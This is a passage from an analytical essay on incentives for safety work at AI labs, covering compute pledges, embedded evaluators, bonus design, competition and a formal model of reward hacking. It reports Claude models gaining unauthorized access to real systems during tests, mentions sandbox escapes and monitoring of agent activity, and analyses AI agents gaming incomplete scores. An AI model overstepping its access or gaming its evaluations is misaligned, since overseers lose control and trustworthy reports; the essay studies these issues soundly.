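OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it announced its Superalignment team and promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

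Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never got close to that share. His half-dozen anonymous sources said it received a much smaller share through the company's ordinary quarterly budget. Leaders also routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. It disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

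Tech Brew later cited *The New Yorker*'s finding that the team got about 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware.

It is hard to work out how much compute the team should have received. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute to the effort, so it could perhaps have counted their compute too. If a lab's total compute triples, 5 percent of the original amount becomes less than 2 percent of the new total, so we can't easily compare *The New Yorker*'s figure with the pledge without knowing which total it refers to. Kahn's sources agreed, however, that the team's share was far too low under any reading of the promise.

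A company can measure chip-hours much more easily than a model's hidden aims, so the difficulty of measurement doesn't excuse the failure. But OpenAI hadn't settled how to count chip-hours, and nobody outside the company could check. According to Kahn's sources, Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI who co-led the team, was its only member with enough influence to argue for more chip-hours, and the team lost that influence when he stopped working there. If the reserve depended on his standing with management, it was not very secure.

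### Anthropic's reassignment of engineers

Anthropic imposed stricter limits on itself in 2026, before its moves that autumn. In early April, its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defenses. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left model training to work on security and safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

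The exit criteria gave engineers who wanted to get back to building products a reason to finish the security work. But this works only if the company can tell when the security work is done. Much of it was fairly easy to verify, such as reducing the number of accounts with access to model weights and blocking outbound internet traffic by default.

A lab can pause capability work and still spend the time on the wrong safety work. Anthropic says the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organizations. In July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests in an outside company's environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake.

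### Embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators could make it harder for a lab to break its promises quietly. In September 2026, Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with about as much access as employees have, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

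METR is more independent. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had received desks, company computers and access to internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require them to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that evaluators must not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

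METR has already shown that it will criticize Anthropic. In May, before it had this access, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report from the company and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One of its complaints was that a survey of how staff used the model was too small and its questions too coarse. METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report, on 20 October and 5 November.

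OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October it fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC story, reports that two of them said they were fired over their contact with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputed this. If colleagues believe the two employees, the firings could discourage safety work more than any bonus scheme does.

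On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside the company assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

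These are serious projects, but they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can talk to only some of its staff. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. An evaluator with that task could have noticed the missing compute in 2023.

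Evaluators could also judge how thoroughly the researcher did her check, even if it found no problems. That would affect her incentives only if her managers considered the evaluator's opinion when deciding promotions, and none of the published terms mention this. If managers did consider it, staff might become less candid with evaluators.

### Security in Microsoft's staff reviews

The remaining option is to measure safety better and reward everyone for it, including the people who build environments and write code. Microsoft has tried this with cybersecurity. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into its email service and read the messages of senior US officials. In April 2024, a US government review board concluded that the company's security culture was inadequate.

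Microsoft responded partly by changing how it set pay. Brad Smith, its president, told Congress that from July 2024, cybersecurity alone would determine a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses. In August the company made security a "core priority" for every employee. Staff had to describe their contribution to security in their performance reviews, and managers had to consider it when they recommended bonuses, raises and promotions.

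This is close to rewarding both tasks, a policy in Holmström's lecture, except that managers use judgment instead of a formula. It also covers work that a separate security team can't do. A programmer who takes an extra day to write safer code can now mention it in her review, though her manager may struggle to tell whether the code is safer.

In April 2025, Microsoft reported that the equivalent of 34,000 engineers had worked full-time on security for 11 months. It also reported that 99 percent of employees had completed security training and that five of its 28 security objectives were nearly complete. These figures suggest that the company shifted a lot of effort to security, but they measure activity more than safety. The new pay rules also came with direct orders from management, so we can't tell how much of the effort was due to pay.

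In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and broke into hundreds of organizations, including the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. Microsoft had released an incomplete fix earlier that month. The attack shows that customers could learn little about their own risk from the internal progress figures. But one attack isn't enough to show that the policy failed, since much of the software was older than the policy and there might have been more attacks without it.

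### Injury rates at Texas City

The bonus plan at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, included a safety measure, but not one that tracked the risk of a major accident. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed and formed a vapor cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The refinery's injury rate had been low. Most workplace injuries come from things like falls and cuts, and a company can prevent many of them without making an explosion any less likely. Engineers call the prevention of explosions, fires and major leaks process safety. The US Chemical Safety Board's investigation of the accident and an independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker both found that BP had treated low injury rates as evidence of good process safety.

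According to the Board, cost control made up 50 percent of the refinery's bonus plan and safety made up 10 percent, and the only safety measure in 2003 and 2004 was the injury rate. If BP had raised safety's weight to 50 percent without changing the measure, staff would have had more reason to prevent falls and perhaps less time to inspect the tower. An AI lab could also rely on the wrong measure if it treated a high refusal rate as evidence that a model had no hidden aims.

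The oil industry later developed better measures. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard for counting leaks and smaller failures that can come before a disaster. These happen more often than explosions, so a manager can learn from them within a year.

AI labs could likewise count sandbox escapes, or flawed environments that reviewers approved. But tying bonuses to these counts could encourage underreporting, as China's death ceilings apparently did. The counts would be more trustworthy if embedded evaluators collected them and the lab didn't penalize people for reporting their own mistakes.

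### State ownership and competition

None of these remedies requires the state to own a lab. Private companies already have dedicated safety teams, reassign engineers, let in outside evaluators and include security in performance reviews. Premise 6 is therefore false if it means that no easier remedies exist. It would be more defensible to claim that private labs won't stick to these remedies when rivals are moving faster.

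Some evidence supports that version. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached dangerous limits. Some had made their pledges conditional on what competitors did. Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported the option of a pause, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped together.

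Competition probably threatens a reserve of compute for safety more than it threatens a separate safety team. At $3 million each, 100 safety researchers would cost $300 million a year. If the same lab spent $10 billion a year on compute, reserving 20 percent for safety would take $2 billion away from other uses. The reserve would also slow the next model, while a separate team wouldn't have to. So a private lab can probably keep a well-paid safety team for years, but it will be tempted to take back the compute when a rival releases a better model.

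Companies can adopt even expensive remedies under competition. Anthropic halted most new product features in the spring and postponed training its next model in the autumn, while its rivals were free to continue. But both measures were temporary, and a company short of money might not have taken them.

A law could help labs keep their more expensive promises. If every lab in the country had to reserve a share of its compute for safety and let evaluators check it, no domestic rival would gain by moving that compute to other work. The government would need inspectors and penalties, but it wouldn't need to run the labs or change anyone's pay. The law wouldn't cover Chinese labs, but nationalizing American labs wouldn't bring them under control either.

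State ownership would give the government more direct control, since it could order a lab to set aside compute. But the officials who gave the order could reverse it when they wanted a model sooner, and they might be reluctant to let evaluators publish criticism of their own project. At NASA, the managers responsible for the shuttle's safety were also responsible for its schedule. A regulator that doesn't own the labs would have less reason to excuse a missed safety commitment to meet a launch date.

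## How much the lost effort matters

Going by the field evidence, weaker rewards would probably lead people to put less effort into the rewarded work, with a little of that effort moving to safety work and the rest being lost. Premise 7 is that this exchange is worth making. Whether it is depends on the diversion share and the value of an hour of each kind of work.

For a researcher who doesn't mind risk, Holmström and Milgrom's equation (7) reduces to

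α₁ = B₁ − (diversion share) × B₂

where α₁ is the best reward for capability work, and B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of capability and safety work. Flat pay is best when the right-hand side is zero or negative. If capability work has a positive value, this happens when the last unit of safety work is worth at least this many times the last unit of capability work:

| Diversion share | Ratio needed for flat pay |
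|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 20 |
| 0 | No ratio is high enough |

A small cut in the reward is easier to justify than flat pay. Suppose a unit of capability work is worth 4, the reward is 2 and the diversion share is 0.5. The last unit of capability work takes effort worth 2 to the researcher, so giving it up is a net loss of only 2. A slight cut is therefore worthwhile if a unit of safety work is worth more than 4, while going all the way to flat pay requires it to be worth 8.

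This calculation counts a tired researcher's evening off as a gain, measured on the same scale as everything else. If AI could help or harm millions of people, her evening off hardly matters by comparison. In that case, even the first cut requires a ratio of about 2.

### What sets the two values

An extra hour of safety work should usually be worth more to a lab when it does very little of that work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety in a sample week in July 2026. If doubling safety work is always worth as much as doubling capability work, then at a split of 94 to 6 the next unit of safety work would be worth about 16 times the next unit of capability work. Flat pay would then be best at a diversion share of only 0.064.

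That calculation favors flat pay. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports Anthropic's caution that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing power as training a frontier model. If staff time were split 80 to 20, the ratio would fall to 4 and the diversion share would have to be at least 0.25. And if doubling safety work were worth only half as much as doubling capability work, the required share would rise to 0.5. Some safety work may also be worth nothing until someone finishes it, in which case a few spare hours a week wouldn't help much.

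People disagree even more about the value of capability work. It may bring medical discoveries sooner and save people who would otherwise die waiting. It also brings dangerous systems sooner and leaves less time to prepare for them. It may also keep a careful lab ahead of a careless one. The table adds up these effects using invented numbers.

| View | Benefits sooner | Less time to prepare | Staying ahead | Value of capability work | Safety value needed at a share of 0.5 |
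|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is an ordinary useful technology | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Speed is dangerous | 3 | −4 | 0 | −1 | Any |
| Speed is dangerous, but a careless rival is close behind | 3 | −4 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

Someone who holds the middle view doesn't need premise 5. If capability work does harm, flat pay is an improvement even when the researcher spends every freed hour with her family. But it is a weak remedy for that harm, because she keeps doing whatever capability work she enjoys. In the earlier example with smooth costs, she still did 2 units of it without a bonus. A limit on training runs would reduce capability work more reliably than a smaller bonus.

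Capability work also has some value for safety, because some safety research requires advanced models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes AI agents that worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The agents did far better than two human researchers, but their result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size the company sells. A lab that fell years behind might therefore study problems that the newest systems no longer have.

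This is a reason to give safety researchers access to frontier models, but not necessarily to build the next one sooner. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models without building any. A faster lab also replaces each model sooner, so its researchers may have less time to study each one.

### Losing the lead

A modest loss of effort can eliminate a large part of a lead. Suppose a careful lab is 18 months from a dangerous level of capability and its careless rival is 24 months away. The careful lab expects to get there 6 months before its rival and to spend that time on safeguards. If flat pay slows the careful lab by 20 percent, it needs 22.5 months and its lead shrinks to 1.5 months, while a slowdown of 25 percent leaves it with no lead.

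Losing a fifth of its staff effort might slow the lab by much less than a fifth, because progress also depends on computing power. If progress were proportional to the square root of staff effort, the lab would need about 20 months and keep almost 4 months of its lead.

The 6-month lead adds safeguards only if it lasts until the lab uses it and the lab uses it for safety. If managers would have released the next model immediately, losing the lead removes no safeguards, though which lab is first may still matter. If they would have stopped to test the model, the 6 months could be worth more than years of the researcher's ordinary safety work.

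Labs often cite competition as a reason not to pause. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the company's view that a pause by one lab alone would only change who leads. This view is convenient for a leading lab, and it assumes that rivals are close enough to overtake it. But the same argument would apply to a public lab. If a government flattened pay at OpenAI and Anthropic while Google, Meta and xAI kept their bonuses, it might mostly move the frontier to those three companies.

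### One western project or several

If the government bought every lab, domestic rivals couldn't overtake them, but it would still be unclear whether the US would race China more or less. Forethought treats the size of the American lead as the main influence on this. A longer lead would let the US slow down later, so faster work now might reduce racing at the most dangerous stage. A merged project would also pool the labs' chips, which should speed it up.

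Forethought gives several reasons why the lead might not grow. China might merge its own labs in response. The American project would probably become more bureaucratic and might produce fewer new ideas, and China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A project that politicians had founded to beat China could also be hard to pause, however far ahead it was. Flat pay would add to the delays from bureaucracy if staff responded by working less, so the government could lose some of the time it had gained by pooling chips.

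Forethought tentatively guesses that centralizing wouldn't do much to reduce the risk of AI taking control from people, because racing with China would intensify. It also expects that regulation could restrain several private labs and that competition would improve safety in some respects.

The last point has some theoretical support. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Competition generally leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's total profit, because accidents cost them money and put them at a disadvantage. But the supplier may invest too little, since it doesn't collect the full value of a safer model. A frontier lab is in the supplier's position. Tsoy's model covers only smaller failures, such as bad legal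 advice, not catastrophes.

Having several labs raises both the chance that one builds something disastrous and the chance that one finds a method for making advanced AI safe and shares it. If each of five labs had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 41 percent. If each also had an independent 20 percent chance of finding and sharing a safety method, at least one would succeed 67 percent of the time. The added risk is a stronger objection to having several labs if one disaster is irreversible, though it is weaker if labs would share a valuable discovery in time.

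Forethought also acknowledges that its guess could be wrong, because regulation of private labs may fail and China may not have enough chips to speed up. It puts the risk from AI systems with the wrong aims below 10 percent, but acknowledges that many people put it higher. Those people should worry more about racing relative to concentration of power, which is Forethought's main worry. Its firmest claim is that it is very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad. It also thinks the gap between good and bad versions of each arrangement is probably much larger than the gap between having one project and having several. If so, how a government oversees the labs may matter more than whether it merges them.

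### Private companies under government oversight

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI development to private companies and relying on the government to restrain them. People and governments around the world would buy shares in one or more AGI companies. The host government, probably the US, would set safety rules and could stop a company from developing or selling a dangerous system. It would also promise not to nationalize the company.

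Bostrom's main safety argument is that the company could decide against building a system and the government could separately forbid it. In a state project modeled on the Manhattan Project, the government would make both decisions, with less outside scrutiny. He also hopes that foreign shareholders would feel less need to race, because they would profit from the American company's success. He admits this isn't currently enough to make rival countries abandon their own projects.

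Staff could keep their bonuses and shares under his proposal, so there would be no lost effort to make up for. But the multitask problem would remain. Suppose the researcher rushes her check for hidden aims to return to the benchmark. Her company's board and the government's inspectors may both see a clean result and have no reason to stop the release. Their vetoes help only if someone has done the checking well or the inspectors do their own.

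The plan for wide share ownership could also weaken the government's veto. Bostrom wants political and economic elites to hold shares so that they would oppose a government seizure, but they would also lose money if the government halted a profitable model. Huddleston and DeHaven made a similar objection to state ownership of shares. Foreign investors may also doubt a promise that a later president could break. Bostrom suggests treaties, data centers abroad, and even switches that would let a group of countries shut down American data centers, but a government that wanted control of AI might never agree to those.

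He doesn't claim that private companies can race safely. If several companies are close together, one that stops to add safeguards may lose to a less careful competitor, so he leaves open whether there should be many AGI companies or only one. Licensing a single company would reduce domestic racing, and the government could still let that company pay commercial salaries.

### AI systems that do the research

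The examples so far assume that people do the research, but Anthropic's figures suggest that this is changing quickly. The company says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. It also says it doesn't reward people for how many lines they write.

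By August, Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90 percent of the work, and did none of it entirely on its own.

These figures are all self-reported. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Anthropic might want to look advanced to investors or alarming to regulators. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, warns that public evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

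In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent thought AI had raised their output about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a lower outside estimate, a low-confidence guess that AI made work about 1.55 times faster. The two figures measure slightly different things, but Redwood also thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put the speed-up closer to 1.5 than to 4.

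METR examined Anthropic's overall progress with access to internal data. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to using AI in research. These estimates were very uncertain, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

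Lost human effort may still matter a lot, even though Claude writes four fifths of the code. Agents at Anthropic spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to respond, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. If a lab has plenty of idle agents but little human attention to spare, a researcher who works a quarter fewer hours could reduce output by about a quarter, whoever writes the code. Her lost hours would matter less only as agents learned to finish more work without her.

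The same is true of an hour she moves to safety work, because she can direct agents there too. But agents are probably more useful for improving a score than for deciding whether to trust a clean check, so an hour on the benchmark may start a lot of work while an hour on the check still yields about an hour of thought. This makes each capability hour she gives up a bigger loss, but it may also make careful human judgment about safety scarcer and more valuable.

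### The people who still make the decisions

Anthropic says that people still have the advantage over AI in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Its hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment than on particular technical skills, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. If this continues, fewer people will decide how much safety work a lab does, and how they are rewarded will matter more.

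Company shares barely rewarded the researcher for an extra evening on the benchmark, but they could strongly influence someone who decides how to use the lab's chips. Suppose this decision-maker owns $100 million of shares, and moving computing power from safety to the next model would raise the company's value by 1 percent. The move would add $1 million to the value of her shares, compared with the $770 that a $10 million contribution added in the earlier example.

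Flat pay for a few such people would be much cheaper than flat pay for a whole lab, and a private company could introduce it. It might also reduce effort very little, since senior staff with great influence over AI have plenty of other reasons to work hard. But their diversion share would depend on what they wanted besides money. A leader who cared mainly about beating a rival might allocate the chips the same way even on a civil service salary.

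Much of what these people do is as hard to measure as the researcher's check. Anthropic's offline monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person. If each case took an hour, one or two people could read them all. Nobody could easily tell whether they had read carefully, and a mistake could let a dangerous pattern continue across thousands of agents.

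Even ordinary engineers now make more of these choices. One told the company's researchers that work felt like facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". When an agent finishes a benchmark run, it asks the engineer for its next instruction, but nothing prompts the engineer to start an investigation no one has assigned. Removing a bonus wouldn't stop the agents' requests, so a lab might do better to reserve part of the engineer's week for safety work.

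### AI agents trained on incomplete scores

Labs also reward the AI systems themselves, many of which they train to score well on tasks. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang apply the multitask result to this training. The AI's work has several qualities, such as correct code and an honest account of what it did, but the lab's score covers only some of them.

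The AI has a fixed amount of effort to divide between these qualities. It behaves as if it gave each one a weight. Let w be how much the lab values a quality, r how strongly the score rewards it, and λ how far the AI follows the score instead of the lab's real goal. The weights are then

scored quality: λr + (1 − λ)w

unscored quality: (1 − λ)w

When λ is 0, the AI's objective is the same as the lab's, and as λ approaches 1, that objective depends almost entirely on the score. Wang and Huang prove that for any λ between 0 and 1, the AI puts too little effort into the unscored qualities. They assume that effort has diminishing returns and that the AI puts some effort into everything.

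The size of the problem depends on λ. Suppose the AI has 10 units of effort to divide between two qualities, each worth 1 to the lab, and the score rewards only one, with r = 1. If e units of effort produce 2√e of a quality, the AI divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights.

| λ | Effort on scored quality | Effort on unscored quality | Value lost to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
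| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 23% |

Wang and Huang call the result inevitable for any optimized AI agent. The proof is sound for their model, but the model assumes that λ is above zero and that the score gives no weight to some qualities. The second assumption is much stronger than the claim that a score is simpler than the work it measures. A single number can be a perfect score if it adds up all the qualities with the right weights. In the example, an AI that maximized the sum of both qualities would do what the lab wanted.

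Wang and Huang respond to a similar objection by pointing out that a single score lets the AI improve in only one direction. That is true, but the lab's goal in their model is also a single weighted sum, so one direction is enough if it is the right one. In practice, nobody knows how to write such a score for hidden aims or the soundness of a safety case. The problem is therefore fairly described as "very likely", but the proof does not show that it is "inevitable".

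They also argue that the problem gets worse as AI agents use more tools, because tools can interact. Ten tools have 45 possible pairs and a hundred have 4,950, so a lab that adds tests in proportion to the number of tools will check a shrinking fraction of the pairs. The proof that coverage shrinks doesn't show how much value the lab loses, because most pairs might not matter and a test of the finished product could catch faults from many pairs at once. They also suggest that very capable agents would start to undermine the scoring itself, but they say this is a conjecture.

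In this model, total effort never falls, so weakening the score only changes how the AI divides its effort. If the lab could set r to zero for every quality, the AI would divide its effort exactly as the lab wished. Human employees don't work this way, which makes them harder to manage. Removing an AI's scores would also change the agent, however, because labs use scores to teach AI systems many of their abilities and to bring their behavior closer to what the lab wants.

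Changing human pay would not remove this bias. An AI trained to produce code that passes tests would have the same incentive however much the person who wrote the tests was paid. Flat pay could still help if that person used her spare hours to cover what the tests had missed, but the benefit would again depend on her diversion share.
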